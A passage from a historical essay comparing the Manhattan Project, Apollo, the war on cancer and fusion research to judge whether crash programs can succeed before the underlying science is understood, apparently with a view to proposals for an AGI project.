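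The remaining source of neutrons was spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit. The physicist Emilio Segrè's group measured it at a field station in a canyon several miles from Los Alamos, away from the laboratory's radiation. The first plutonium samples came from cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, and their rate of spontaneous fission was low enough for the gun to work.

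Meanwhile, other physicists at Los Alamos were measuring low-energy fission in uranium-235, mainly to evaluate a proposed bomb made of uranium hydride. The hydride bomb proved a poor idea, but the measurements showed that a nucleus could often absorb a neutron without splitting. When a plutonium-239 nucleus does this, it becomes plutonium-240. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had anticipated in about April 1943 that this isotope might form and split spontaneously, but nobody had a sample to test.

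In the spring of 1944 Segrè's group built equipment that could measure five milligrams of plutonium at once. They now had plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, where it had absorbed many more neutrons than the cyclotron samples. By July they were sure that the reactor plutonium split spontaneously at a significantly higher rate than those samples. Fermi suggested that plutonium-240 was the cause. When the group exposed a sample to more neutrons, the rate rose again. The full-scale plant at Hanford would irradiate its plutonium heavily, so that plutonium would have the same problem.

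*Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) reports that plutonium-240 emits 920 neutrons per gram per second. Reed calculates the effect on a gun-type bomb, in which a projectile moving at about 1,000 meters per second needs some 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel the last 10 centimeters. If 1% of the 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb were plutonium-240, about three nuclei would split spontaneously in that time and release about seven neutrons. The chance of no spontaneous fission would be about 5%. If assembly took 5 microseconds, the same calculation gives a chance of about 86%.

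No gun that an aircraft could carry would close that gap, because a gun's weight grew with the square of the speed it had to deliver. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another huge isotope-separation plant, which the project could not finish in time. On July 17, 1944, the laboratory's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun.

They turned to implosion, in which surrounding explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to exceed criticality. The official history calls implosion the only real hope, "and from current evidence a not very good one". Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month. One new division, under the physicist Robert Bacher, studied implosion and designed the bomb, while another, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, developed its explosives. *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) describes how the plutonium metallurgists switched from purifying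 the metal to making it into precise, stable shapes. Chemists had nearly reached the extreme purity that the gun needed, but implosion did not require it.

Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, had proposed implosion as early as 1942, and Seth Neddermeyer was running small experiments on it at Los Alamos from 1943. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann suggested using far more explosive, which would assemble the core faster and compress it, so the bomb would need less plutonium. The laboratory then gave the work higher priority, but the tests went badly. Photographs of imploding metal cylinders showed jets shooting ahead of the main mass. Some scientists wondered whether the jets were optical illusions.

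An ordinary explosion spreads outward from the point where it starts. The designers needed many explosions to merge into one wave that moved inward and reached every side of the core at the same time. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (Brown and Borovina, 2021) lists how to create such a wave among several things that were still practically unknown in the spring of 1944, along with how to fire the charges simultaneously and how plutonium would behave as its density changed. Kistiakowsky's division solved the first problem with explosive lenses, which are charges shaped to bend a blast wave much as glass bends light. Luis Alvarez supplied electrical detonators precise enough to set them off together. The work took hundreds of experiments. The team successfully tested the plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, one day short of a year after the laboratory abandoned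 the gun design for plutonium.

### Several bets at once

The project survived the failure of the plutonium gun design partly because its leaders had funded several routes to a bomb, since they did not know which would work.

Producing uranium-235 was the clearest example. It is chemically identical to uranium-238, so the two have to be separated by their slight difference in mass. Laboratory instruments could do this with magnets, which bend the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, but one instrument in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram. Gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, looked more promising but required an enormous plant.

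Between June and December 1942, one of the four methods for making bomb fuel dropped out, and Bush did not think he could safely discard another. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, a smaller electromagnetic plant, and facilities for heavy water, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The heavy water was a backup in case graphite failed to slow neutrons properly in the Hanford reactors. The graphite worked, and the project never used the heavy water on a large scale.

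The project pursued three uranium routes, two plutonium routes and four bomb designs, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), a blog post on work by the management scholars Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch. Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011) describes two ways to manage uncertainties that nobody can foresee, and the plutonium program relied on both. One is to develop different solutions at once, and the other is to learn by trial and error.

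If three methods each have an independent, even chance of succeeding in time, funding all three in parallel rather than just one raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 87.5%. In practice, the project combined its rival enrichment methods into one production chain, after engineers found that a third process, thermal diffusion, could enrich uranium slightly and feed the other two plants. They could do this only because the plants already existed or were under construction.

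Funding several approaches at once works when researchers can name the candidates. Nobody knew in 1942 which enrichment process would succeed, but physicists could describe each one and estimate what a plant would require. If every known approach had lacked some essential idea, funding them all would not have helped.

Each bomb fuel was also a backup for the other. On August 7, 1944, three weeks after the plutonium gun was canceled, Groves gave General George Marshall a new timetable. He promised small implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. He was more confident of a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, with one or two more by the end of the year, according to the Department of Energy. If implosion had failed, the United States would still have had an atomic bomb that summer, but it would have had far fewer bombs in total, and the plutonium from Hanford would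 have been useless for the war.

### The money and the workforce

The early cost estimates reflected how little anyone knew about production. Groves recalls in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), that in September 1942 the project was expected to cost less than $100 million. That December, Bush told Roosevelt that the full program would cost $400 million and that scientists had raised their estimate of the material needed for each bomb. The final cost was about $2 billion, five times Bush's figure. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that secrecy hid the overrun.

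Most of the money went into making bomb fuel. The figures below, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, cover spending through the end of 1945 and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: uranium enrichment, pilot reactor, town and utilities | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford: plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
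| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's total spending. Wellerstein, in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), calculates that nearly three-quarters of all spending went on building plants and the rest on running them. The government was paying for a system that could keep producing bombs after the first few.

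The workforce had a similar distribution. It reached 125,310 in June 1944, and about half a million people had worked on the project by the end of the war, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The total is high partly because of turnover, since about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month. Los Alamos and its related sites employed at most a couple of thousand people.

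The government spent heavily before the science was complete, which matters for premise 1. It had spent about $880 million by the end of July 1944, according to monthly accounts from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which the historian Stan Norris posted in reply to Wellerstein. Employment had already peaked by then, and monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August. Los Alamos had just dropped its only well-developed design for a plutonium bomb, and Hanford was still under construction.

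### Was it "mostly engineering"?

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, later said the project was "not really science, it was mostly engineering". The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar quotes him approvingly in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*. He argues that physicists had worked out the essential theory of fission by the summer of 1942, and that the biggest remaining obstacle was separating uranium isotopes. He considers even implosion mainly a job for precision engineering, electronics and chemistry once theorists understood the principles.

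Wellerstein reaches a similar view from the project's budget. He also cites Oppenheimer, who told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. Wellerstein thinks Germany failed to build a bomb mainly because it never turned laboratory knowledge into an industrial program.

In the official history of Los Alamos, Hawkins and colleagues write that the laboratory's task was "not one of development and engineering in the ordinary sense". They call it organized research in a region that scientists had explored only in outline, with many problems that nobody could anticipate until the work was well under way. They also write that by April 1943 nuclear physics held no great remaining uncertainties and that the hardest problems would come in development and engineering. The plutonium crisis supports both judgments. Physicists already understood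 spontaneous fission, but they had to make plutonium-240 before they could find out how much trouble it would cause.

The share of a budget spent on research is a poor measure of how much a project has left to discover. Los Alamos received 4% of the money, but its work determined whether the plutonium from a $390 million plant could be used in the war. Tests on a few milligrams of plutonium were enough to show that the gun design would fail.

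"Mostly engineering" is a fair description of the work left on the uranium bomb after 1942. Scientists could list the remaining tasks: enrich enough uranium, refine the nuclear measurements, and build a gun from largely familiar parts. But nobody knew yet which enrichment process would work at full scale. The weapon was used on Hiroshima without a full test, both because scientists were confident in it and because uranium-235 was too scarce to spare.

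The plutonium bomb was closer to an open research problem. In 1942 nobody could have listed everything it would take, because the eventual solution depended on a technique that did not yet exist and on the properties of a metal that had barely been produced. It was still far more tractable than a problem whose governing principles are unknown. Theorists could write down the equations for an implosion, though they needed IBM punched-card machines to solve them. Experimenters could photograph a failed implosion and see which part of the wave had gone wrong, and everyone agreed on what the bomb had to do.

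Premise 1 therefore fits the Manhattan Project only in a weaker form: the physicists understood the basic principles and could find the remaining gaps by measurement soon enough to change course. Proponents of an AGI project who rely on this precedent have to show that researchers can recognize what is missing and test possible solutions quickly, but not that they already know everything they need.

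## What Apollo knew and what it had to discover

Premise 1 fits the moon landing better than it fits the plutonium bomb. According to the space historian John Logsdon, the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had derived the fundamental laws of rocketry by 1898, more than sixty years before Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing in May 1961. Planners could use those laws to calculate how large a moon rocket had to be, but they had no theory for making its main engine burn steadily.

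### The rocket equation

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backward. How much speed it gains depends on how fast the exhaust leaves and how much of the starting mass is propellant:

change in velocity = exhaust velocity × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the final mass is everything left after the burn, including the engine and the empty tanks.

Leaving Earth orbit for the moon takes a change in velocity of about 3.1 km/s. An engine that burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen has an exhaust velocity of about 4.1 km/s. The starting mass must therefore be *e*^(3.1/4.1), or about 2.1, times the final mass, so a little over half of the starting mass is propellant.

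A planner can use the same calculation to compare fuels without building anything. Hydrogen gives about 40% more exhaust velocity than kerosene, according to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023), a history of the Apollo rockets. With kerosene the ratio rises to about 2.9, and each ton sent toward the moon needs 1.9 tons of propellant, instead of 1.1 with hydrogen. A NASA committee recommended hydrogen for the upper stages well before Kennedy's speech. The equation follows from Newton's laws and holds for a rocket of any size, whereas AI's scaling formulas are curves fitted to experiments.

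Planners could therefore list the work. Logsdon writes that NASA's staff chose a lunar landing as their long-term goal in 1959. In October 1960 the NASA manager George Low formed a small group to work out spacecraft weights, launcher requirements and a development schedule, as his memo in NASA's *Project Apollo* shows. In April 1961 Wernher von Braun, who directed NASA's rocket center in Alabama, told Vice President Johnson that the landing needed a rocket ten times as capable as the Soviet ones of the time. He wrote in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961) that "an all-out crash program" could achieve the landing in 1967 or 1968, a year or two earlier than it happened.

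The cost estimates were much worse, since planners could use the equation to calculate the vehicle's mass but not its price. In 1958 the Air Force had offered to land someone on the moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. Another reply to Johnson in April 1961 put the cost of a 1967 landing at about $33 billion, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

### Choosing a mission plan

In 1961 NASA had not yet decided how to make the trip. NASA's *60 years ago* describes three candidates:

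- **Direct ascent.** One enormous rocket, the Nova, would send up a large spacecraft that landed on the moon and flew home. Nova needed nearly twice the thrust of the Saturn V, the rocket that NASA eventually used.
- **Earth orbit rendezvous.** Several smaller rockets would carry up the parts of the same large spacecraft, and crews would assemble it in Earth orbit.
- **Lunar orbit rendezvous.** One Saturn V would send two craft to the moon. Two astronauts would go down in a small lander while a third stayed in orbit with the ship that would take them home.

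At first, most engineers thought the third plan was too dangerous, because a failed rendezvous in lunar orbit would strand the astronauts 240,000 miles from help. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, promoted it anyway. In a NASA report of October 1961, he and his colleagues argued that leaving the return capsule and its propulsion in lunar orbit would greatly reduce the weight that had to leave Earth.

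Landing the ship that took the crew home would have required much more propellant, because it carried a heat shield, parachutes and supplies that were useless on the lunar surface. Going down from lunar orbit and back up takes a total velocity change of about 4 km/s. Propellants that can be stored for days have an exhaust velocity of about 3 km/s, so by the rocket equation, every ton that makes the round trip needs about 2.8 tons of propellant. Sending that propellant to the moon means starting with at least roughly 6 tons in Earth orbit, not counting the tanks or the fuel for braking into lunar orbit.

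Houbolt bypassed his managers and wrote to NASA's associate administrator in November 1961. Von Braun, who had preferred assembly in Earth orbit, came to support lunar orbit rendezvous by June 1962, and NASA announced that choice on July 11. The president's science advisers kept trying to get the decision reversed, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft.

NASA could reject the Nova rocket on paper, whereas the Manhattan Project built rival enrichment plants. Calculation showed how big Nova had to be, and experience suggested it would not be ready by 1970. But NASA's managers also had to judge how risky a rendezvous would be before anyone had performed one.

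### Rendezvous and the lunar surface

Physicists had understood orbits since Newton, but engineers disagreed about how hard it would be for two spacecraft to meet in orbit. In *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history of the decision, one Langley engineer recalls that a layman would have thought it impossible that century, while another says his group never considered it very complicated.

Pilots did have to learn some unfamiliar habits. A spacecraft that fires its engine toward a target ahead of it rises into a higher, slower orbit and falls behind. James McDivitt ran into this problem in June 1965 on Gemini 4, part of the two-person program NASA flew to prepare for Apollo. He tried to fly up to his own spent rocket stage and gave up after using much of his fuel. In December 1965 Gemini 6 followed a calculated sequence of burns and stopped within a few feet of Gemini 7, and three months later Gemini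 8 docked with an unmanned target. By then NASA had been committed to a rendezvous in lunar orbit for more than three years.

Theory could not settle what the lunar surface was like. According to a 1961 Air Force plan reproduced by Astronautix, the best photographs showed nothing smaller than about half a mile across. The planners concluded that the only practical landing gear was one that could handle extremely rough ground. The astronomer Thomas Gold had suggested that deep dust might cover much of the moon and that a lander could sink into it.

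In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's Hugh Dryden expected a robot to land softly on the Moon in August 1963. The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing in February 1966. NASA's Surveyor 1 followed in June, and its feet sank only a few centimeters. Later Surveyors dug into the soil with a scoop. Designers of the crewed lander had started work in 1962, so they had to assume how strong the ground was years before anyone could check. Their assumption turned out to be right, but if it had been wrong, they would have found out very late.

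NASA's planners had listed two more unknowns in 1960: whether people could function for long without weight, and whether particles from solar flares would make them ill. Gemini 7's crew settled the question of weightlessness by spending two weeks in orbit. NASA never fully answered the question about radiation. The planners had hoped for forecasts of flares days ahead, but NASA instead monitored the sun and accepted the remaining risk on short flights. One of the most intense solar storms of the period came in August 1972, between the last two moon landings.

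### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V off the ground. Each produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust (6.7 million newtons) and burned three tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. NASA had insisted on familiar fuels and proven designs, and an executive at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engine, called it "a big dumb engine". Work on it began before Kennedy's speech. Rocketdyne's contract dated from January 1959 and drew on earlier Air Force research, and in April 1961 a prototype combustion chamber briefly reached 1.64 million pounds of thrust.

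The difficulty was the F-1 engine's size. Propellants entered the chamber through the injector, a metal plate about a meter across with thousands of holes. If a pressure wave makes the propellants near it burn faster, the burning strengthens the wave. In the F-1, such waves swirled around the chamber about 500 times a second, and in 20 of the first 44 injector tests the pressure swings were larger than the chamber's average pressure. Rocketdyne then tried to enlarge the injector of a smaller engine, the H-1, but gave up because a design that worked at one size did not work at the other.

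On June 28, 1962, instability destroyed a complete engine on the test stand, and two more were lost in the following months. In November von Braun told his superiors that a decade of research had not produced an adequate understanding of the process. Engine makers had to use "almost a completely empirical approach", he wrote, and a cure for one engine usually did not work on another. In January 1963 Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, asked whether it was time to start a backup. The engineers persuaded him that a backup would only distract them.

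Rocketdyne and NASA began Project First, a program to deal with combustion instability in the F-1 engine, in October 1962. It accounted for about 2,000 of the F-1's roughly 3,200 full-scale tests, according to Oefelein and Yang's *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (1993). The engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, the copper walls that divide the injector's face into compartments. Waiting for instability to appear by chance would have taken hundreds of firings, so they exploded small bombs inside the running engine and timed its recovery. The engine had to recover within 45 milliseconds, Rocketdyne's Robert Biggs recalls in NASA's *Remembering the Giants* (2023).

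One of the most important changes was to make the fuel holes bigger. In one injector, the engineers widened them from 4.0 to 7.1 millimeters, which cut the speed of the fuel by about two-thirds. The fuel then formed larger drops that burned farther from the injector, where they added less energy to the waves. With this change, the injector recovered from a bomb for the first time, although it took 420 milliseconds on average. New spray angles and other adjustments shortened the time, and NASA approved the flight design in January 1965.

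Researchers at Princeton had shown with small rocket motors that moving the flame away from the injector calmed the waves, so Rocketdyne knew where to look for a fix. But only full-scale firings could show whether a particular injector was stable. All 65 F-1 engines that flew worked, although Rocketdyne's William Brennan said in 1967 that the causes of the instability were "still not completely understood", and in 1993 Oefelein and Yang still described predicting such instabilities as a significant challenge.

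Four engines were destroyed when a vane in the oxygen pump broke, each time about 110 seconds into a firing. Two investigations could not explain the timing, and the engineers put it down to coincidence. They made changes to reduce wear and limited how long any one pump wheel could run. Biggs says that people who knew the engine were nervous at 110 seconds on every flight.

In 1962 nobody could have said how many more rounds of testing the F-1 needed, so in that respect it was closer to Watt's steam engine than to the rocket equation. Premise 1 is right about the principles behind Apollo but wrong about the F-1. The engineers succeeded without a full theory because they could repeat the failure whenever they wanted, measure the recovery in milliseconds and try another injector, all of which a crash program could pay for.

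### The Apollo 1 fire

The program's worst failure involved no unknown science. On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire inside their spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material. Investigators thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire. The hatch opened inward, and the rising pressure held it shut.

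Engineers already knew that materials burn much faster in pure oxygen, but they had not treated a ground test with an unfueled rocket as dangerous. Low oversaw the redesign, according to NASA. Engineers replaced much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while it was on the pad. No astronauts flew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968. The repair required money, time and better management, but no new discovery.

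### One sentence, one date, one customer

Apollo had the clear goal that energy research lacked, and it came from one sentence of Kennedy's speech. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* records him saying that the country should commit itself to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out.

Apollo's official aims were broader than a Moon landing. The Congressional Research Service lists five, including preeminence in space and the technology to meet other national interests there. Historians could argue indefinitely about whether the United States achieved those two. In practice the landing took priority, and its deadline ruled out the Nova rocket and any plan that first required a space station.

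NASA was the only customer, so it could prioritize meeting that date over cost. Paul Coffman, who managed development of the Saturn V's upper-stage engine, describes a schedule-driven program in which "cost was no object".

### What Apollo cost

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Casey Dreier rebuilt that figure from NASA's annual budget submissions, and explains in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019) why others differ:

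| Total at the time | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $19.4 billion | An older NASA table that leaves out all indirect costs and some early rocket spending |
| $20.6 billion | Dreier's count of direct costs: spacecraft, rockets, development and operations |
| $25.4 billion | The total NASA gave Congress in 1973 |
| $25.8 billion | Dreier's direct costs plus ground facilities, salaries and overhead |
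| $28 billion | The same plus Gemini and the robotic moon probes |

The largest total is the best measure of what it cost to answer the questions still open in 1961, because it includes Gemini, which tested rendezvous, and the probes that tested the lunar surface. The Congressional Research Service used the smallest total when it compared Apollo with energy research, so its figure of $98 billion in 2008 dollars leaves out about a quarter of the program's cost.

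Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. NASA spent $9.4 billion on rockets and $8.1 billion on spacecraft. The Planetary Society lists only $880 million for engine development, about 3% of the total, although an unstable F-1 engine would have kept the Saturn V on the ground.

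## Crash programs aimed at unsolved science: cancer and fusion

In his State of the Union address of January 1971, eighteen months after the first moon landing, President Richard Nixon asked for the same kind of effort against cancer that "split the atom and took man to the moon". In 1980 Congress set a similar goal for fusion power, with a working plant due by 2000. Both programs had a mandate and a deadline, but they needed knowledge that nobody yet had. They are therefore useful tests of premise 2, under which success can be expected only where researchers already understand the science.

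### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist whose husband had died of cancer in 1952, did more than anyone else to bring about the war on cancer. In an oral history held by Columbia University, she complains that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, wanted to be a storehouse of basic research and not to bring anything to people.

*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) reports that a 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb helped Lasker settle on a plan. Garb wanted the country to make curing cancer a national goal, as it had done with spaceflight. In December 1969, a committee with the same address as Lasker's foundation ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times telling Nixon that he could cure cancer. The advertisement quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston pathologist, as saying that a cure was close and the country lacked only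 the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing. It proposed the nation's 200th birthday, in 1976, as the target date.

Both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution with that date the following summer. Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or the American Cancer Society called it preposterous, and that scientists kept quiet too.

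Lasker also persuaded the Senate to appoint a panel of outside experts, and she picked many of its members. In December 1970 the panel, chaired by the New York investor Benno Schmidt, recommended an independent cancer agency, a comprehensive plan and much more money.

At Senate hearings in March 1971, opponents attacked the comparison with Apollo. Senator Peter Dominick said the necessary breakthroughs had not happened and that nobody could force them. John Cooper, who represented the medical colleges, said researchers lacked the kind of understanding that had supported the space program and the Manhattan Project. Another senator asked whether doctors would already have conquered cancer if the country had spent Apollo's budget on it over the previous ten years. Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, replied "Absolutely no", because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas".

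Schmidt answered that the panel was comparing how the two efforts were organized, not their science. He said that a cancer program, like the space program, needed control over its own plans and budget. This claim is more modest, but it leaves out why NASA could plan so well. George Low's group could set out spacecraft weights and a schedule in 1960 because the rocket equation let them calculate what the trip required. Nobody could make a similar calculation for cancer, regardless of who controlled the budget.

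Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971. Under a compromise, the NCI stayed inside the NIH, but the president would appoint its director, and it could send its budget request straight to the White House. The NCI's annual budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to $762 million in 1976. Over the same years, the budget of the NIH institute most closely associated with basic biology rose from $160 million to $187 million, a cut after inflation.

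### Treating cancer without understanding it

Farber had good reasons for not waiting on theory. In the late 1940s he gave children with leukemia a drug that blocks folic acid, a vitamin that cells need to make DNA, and some improved for a time. Dana-Farber's *Sidney Farber, MD* describes this as the first reported remission from chemotherapy in childhood leukemia. Farber told Congress that the patients who would die that year could not wait for a full explanation of cancer. He added that doctors had often cured diseases long before they knew why a treatment worked, citing vaccination and aspirin.

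By 1971 more evidence supported him. Newsweek's *The War on Cancer*, published that February, reported that half of the children with acute leukemia were alive and well five years after drug treatment began. The disease had formerly killed children within weeks or months. The magazine's correspondent William Gray described how NCI doctors had treated his advanced Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, with four drugs at once, including a derivative of a war gas. Almost three years after his last dose, he was still free of cancer. The doctors had achieved these results by combining drugs and adjusting their order and doses, without knowing what turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one.

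The method had limits. Most of the drugs interfered with cells that were copying their DNA, so they worked least well against cancers in which few cells were dividing at any one time. Doctors had nothing as effective for solid tumors such as breast cancer. Researchers were screening about 15,000 compounds a year to find better drugs. Nicholas Wade's Science article *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971) gives the screening program's unwritten motto as "Nothing too stupid to test". Wade reports that the program had handed out about $330 million since 1955 and missed many of the more useful drugs of the time.

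Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia's Institute of Cancer Research, compared the campaign to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", according to *Richard Nixon's War On Cancer Has Lessons For Biden's New Push Against The Disease*, on the history site Bunk.

Farber and Spiegelman were each right about some cancers. Doctors could use trial and error to improve a drug that already had some effect, as in childhood leukemia, much as Smeaton improved the steam engine. When no treatment worked, they did not know what to vary. Spiegelman had the better argument about the campaign's larger promise, a cure for cancer in general, because specialists already regarded cancer as nearly 200 different diseases with different causes.

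### The search for human cancer viruses

The part of the war on cancer that most resembled Apollo began before the National Cancer Act of 1971. In 1964 the National Cancer Institute set up a program to find the viruses that cause leukemia, and later widened it to other cancers. Its premise was that if viruses caused human cancer, researchers could isolate them and make a vaccine, as they had for polio.

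This was a reasonable guess, because researchers had already shown that viruses cause cancer in chickens, mice, cats and other animals. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered an enzyme that certain viruses use to copy their genes from RNA, a relative of DNA, into DNA. Biologists had thought genetic information could not move in that direction. The discovery explained how these viruses, now called retroviruses, could change a cell permanently. Within months other teams reported similar enzyme activity in the blood cells of leukemia patients. But George Todaro at NCI also found such activity in normal human tissue, and Temin warned that it would take "fantastic luck" for a useful therapy to come immediately.

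NCI ran the program with a planning method that Carl Baker and Louis Carrese had adapted from the charts engineers use to schedule large production projects. Baker, Carrese and the virologist Frank Rauscher drew up the virus plan in three weeks. It listed objectives, possible approaches and the projects each would need. Rettig notes that, unlike engineers using the original method, the planners could not closely estimate how long the work would take, because research was too uncertain. Sponsors therefore could not learn from the plan when anything would be finished.

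Wade's article appeared the day after Nixon signed the act. The program's budget had grown from $10 million in 1964 to $49 million, and virologists had many complaints about how NCI spent it. Three branch chiefs each controlled at least as much money as the whole NIH panel that reviewed virology grants. NCI awarded the money through contracts without the usual review by independent scientists, and at least five members of one chief's review panel held contracts from that same chief. Wade's sources said the arrangement shut out critics and led researchers to all pursue the same approach. Almost all of them spoke anonymously, and academic scientists stood to gain if money moved from contracts to grants, but their account of the review panels was specific.

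Under pressure for results, three teams in the program announced in 1971 that they had found a probable human cancer virus. Rival laboratories concluded that the first candidate was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells, although later tests made this less certain. They dismissed the second as a cat virus. According to *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses*, all the reports in the early 1970s of retroviruses in human cancers were mistaken. Some researchers had detected contamination from animal viruses, and others had misidentified an enzyme that human cells make themselves.

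The National Cancer Institute spent more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars researching cancer viruses over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project cost, according to an MIT News report on the historian Robin Scheffler's work. The Cancer History Project quotes Scheffler comparing the program to a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". The genome project's planners, by contrast, knew that the genome existed and roughly how long it was.

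### What the cancer money bought

The most important result, which contradicted the program's premise, came from work on the Rous sarcoma virus, a retrovirus that gives chickens cancer through a single gene called *src*. In *DNA related to the transforming gene(s) of avian sarcoma viruses* (1976), Stehelin, Varmus, Bishop and colleagues described making a radioactive strand of DNA that would stick only to *src* or something very like it. When they mixed the strand with DNA from healthy birds, it stuck. The gene was already present in those birds, so the virus must have picked it up from a bird's cell.

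Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop won the 1989 Nobel Prize for showing that cells carry genes that can cause cancer when they are damaged or switched on at the wrong time. The damaged forms are now called oncogenes. Chemicals, radiation or an error in copying DNA could do the damage, and most human cancers would need no virus.

Drugs based on this knowledge took much longer. US regulators approved trastuzumab, which targets a protein that some breast cancers overproduce, in 1998. Imatinib, which blocks the abnormal protein behind one form of leukemia, followed in 2001, 30 years after Nixon signed the act.

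Viruses did turn out to cause some human cancers. In 1983 researchers identified two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, as *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* recounts, and a vaccine reached patients in 2006. The vaccine did not target the retroviruses that had attracted most of the excitement in 1971, but work on animal retroviruses gave researchers the methods and concepts they needed when AIDS appeared in the 1980s.

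NCI missed its own targets by decades. In 1971 Rauscher told Newsweek that cutting cancer mortality by a third by 1980 and by two-thirds by 2000 was "very real". Instead, the death rate rose until 1991, then fell 34% by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). That decline roughly meets the 1980 target 43 years late, and only when measured from the 1991 peak. Later officials were no better at forecasting. Aberlin recalls in *Shooting for the Moon* that Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran NCI from 2002 to 2006, repeatedly named 2015 as the year by which cancer would be defeated.

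The American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* estimates that the fall in the cancer death rate since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths in the United States. It attributes most of this to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Five-year survival, adjusted for other causes of death, rose from 63% for people diagnosed in the mid-1990s to 70% for those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. The fall in the death rate is better evidence of progress, because finding a tumor earlier lengthens survival after diagnosis even if the patient dies no later, but it lowers the death rate only if it prevents or delays deaths.

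Part of the decline came from reduced smoking, which weakens the case for crediting it to a research program. The US surgeon general had set out the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1964. Reducing smoking was a known way to prevent many deaths, and it required taxes, warnings and changes in habit rather than a new scientific discovery. Yet in 1975 NCI proposed to spend only 7.4% of its funds on cancer control, the part of its work closest to prevention. Most of the money went to research on questions nobody could answer yet.

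Several people who know the history still think the research money was well spent. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, argues in the cancer center's *Mission Possible?* that the act paid for the tools of cell and molecular biology behind today's treatments. He also thinks Apollo was the wrong comparison, because NASA had the physics it needed and cancer researchers lacked the equivalent. The retrovirologist Hung Fan tells Bayer in *Interview with a Retrovirologist* that research on cancer-causing retroviruses laid the foundations of modern cancer biology. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) connects the planned virus program itself to the emergence of oncogene theory.

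Others doubt that the program was the best way to achieve this. One of Wade's sources, who knew the program closely, thought ordinary grants could have funded the same work for a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Norman Sharpless, then NCI's director, said in *Working Together to End Cancer as We Know It* (2021) that money was probably the least important thing the act provided. He considered the research centers and national statistics it created more important, and people's new willingness to discuss cancer most important of all. He also called the hope of a cure within five to ten years naive.

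The war on cancer failed as a crash program because it did not deliver what its sponsors promised by any date they named, but it did much better as a large increase in research funding. We can't know how much sooner oncogenes were discovered because of the extra money, and no planner in 1971 could have scheduled their discovery. Defending the National Cancer Act by its eventual benefits amounts to arguing for funding many biologists to follow what they find, which is close to what opponents of a NASA-style cancer agency wanted.

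### The conditions for fusion

Unlike cancer researchers, fusion physicists have known since the 1950s exactly what they need to achieve. A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only above 100 million degrees Celsius, when the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

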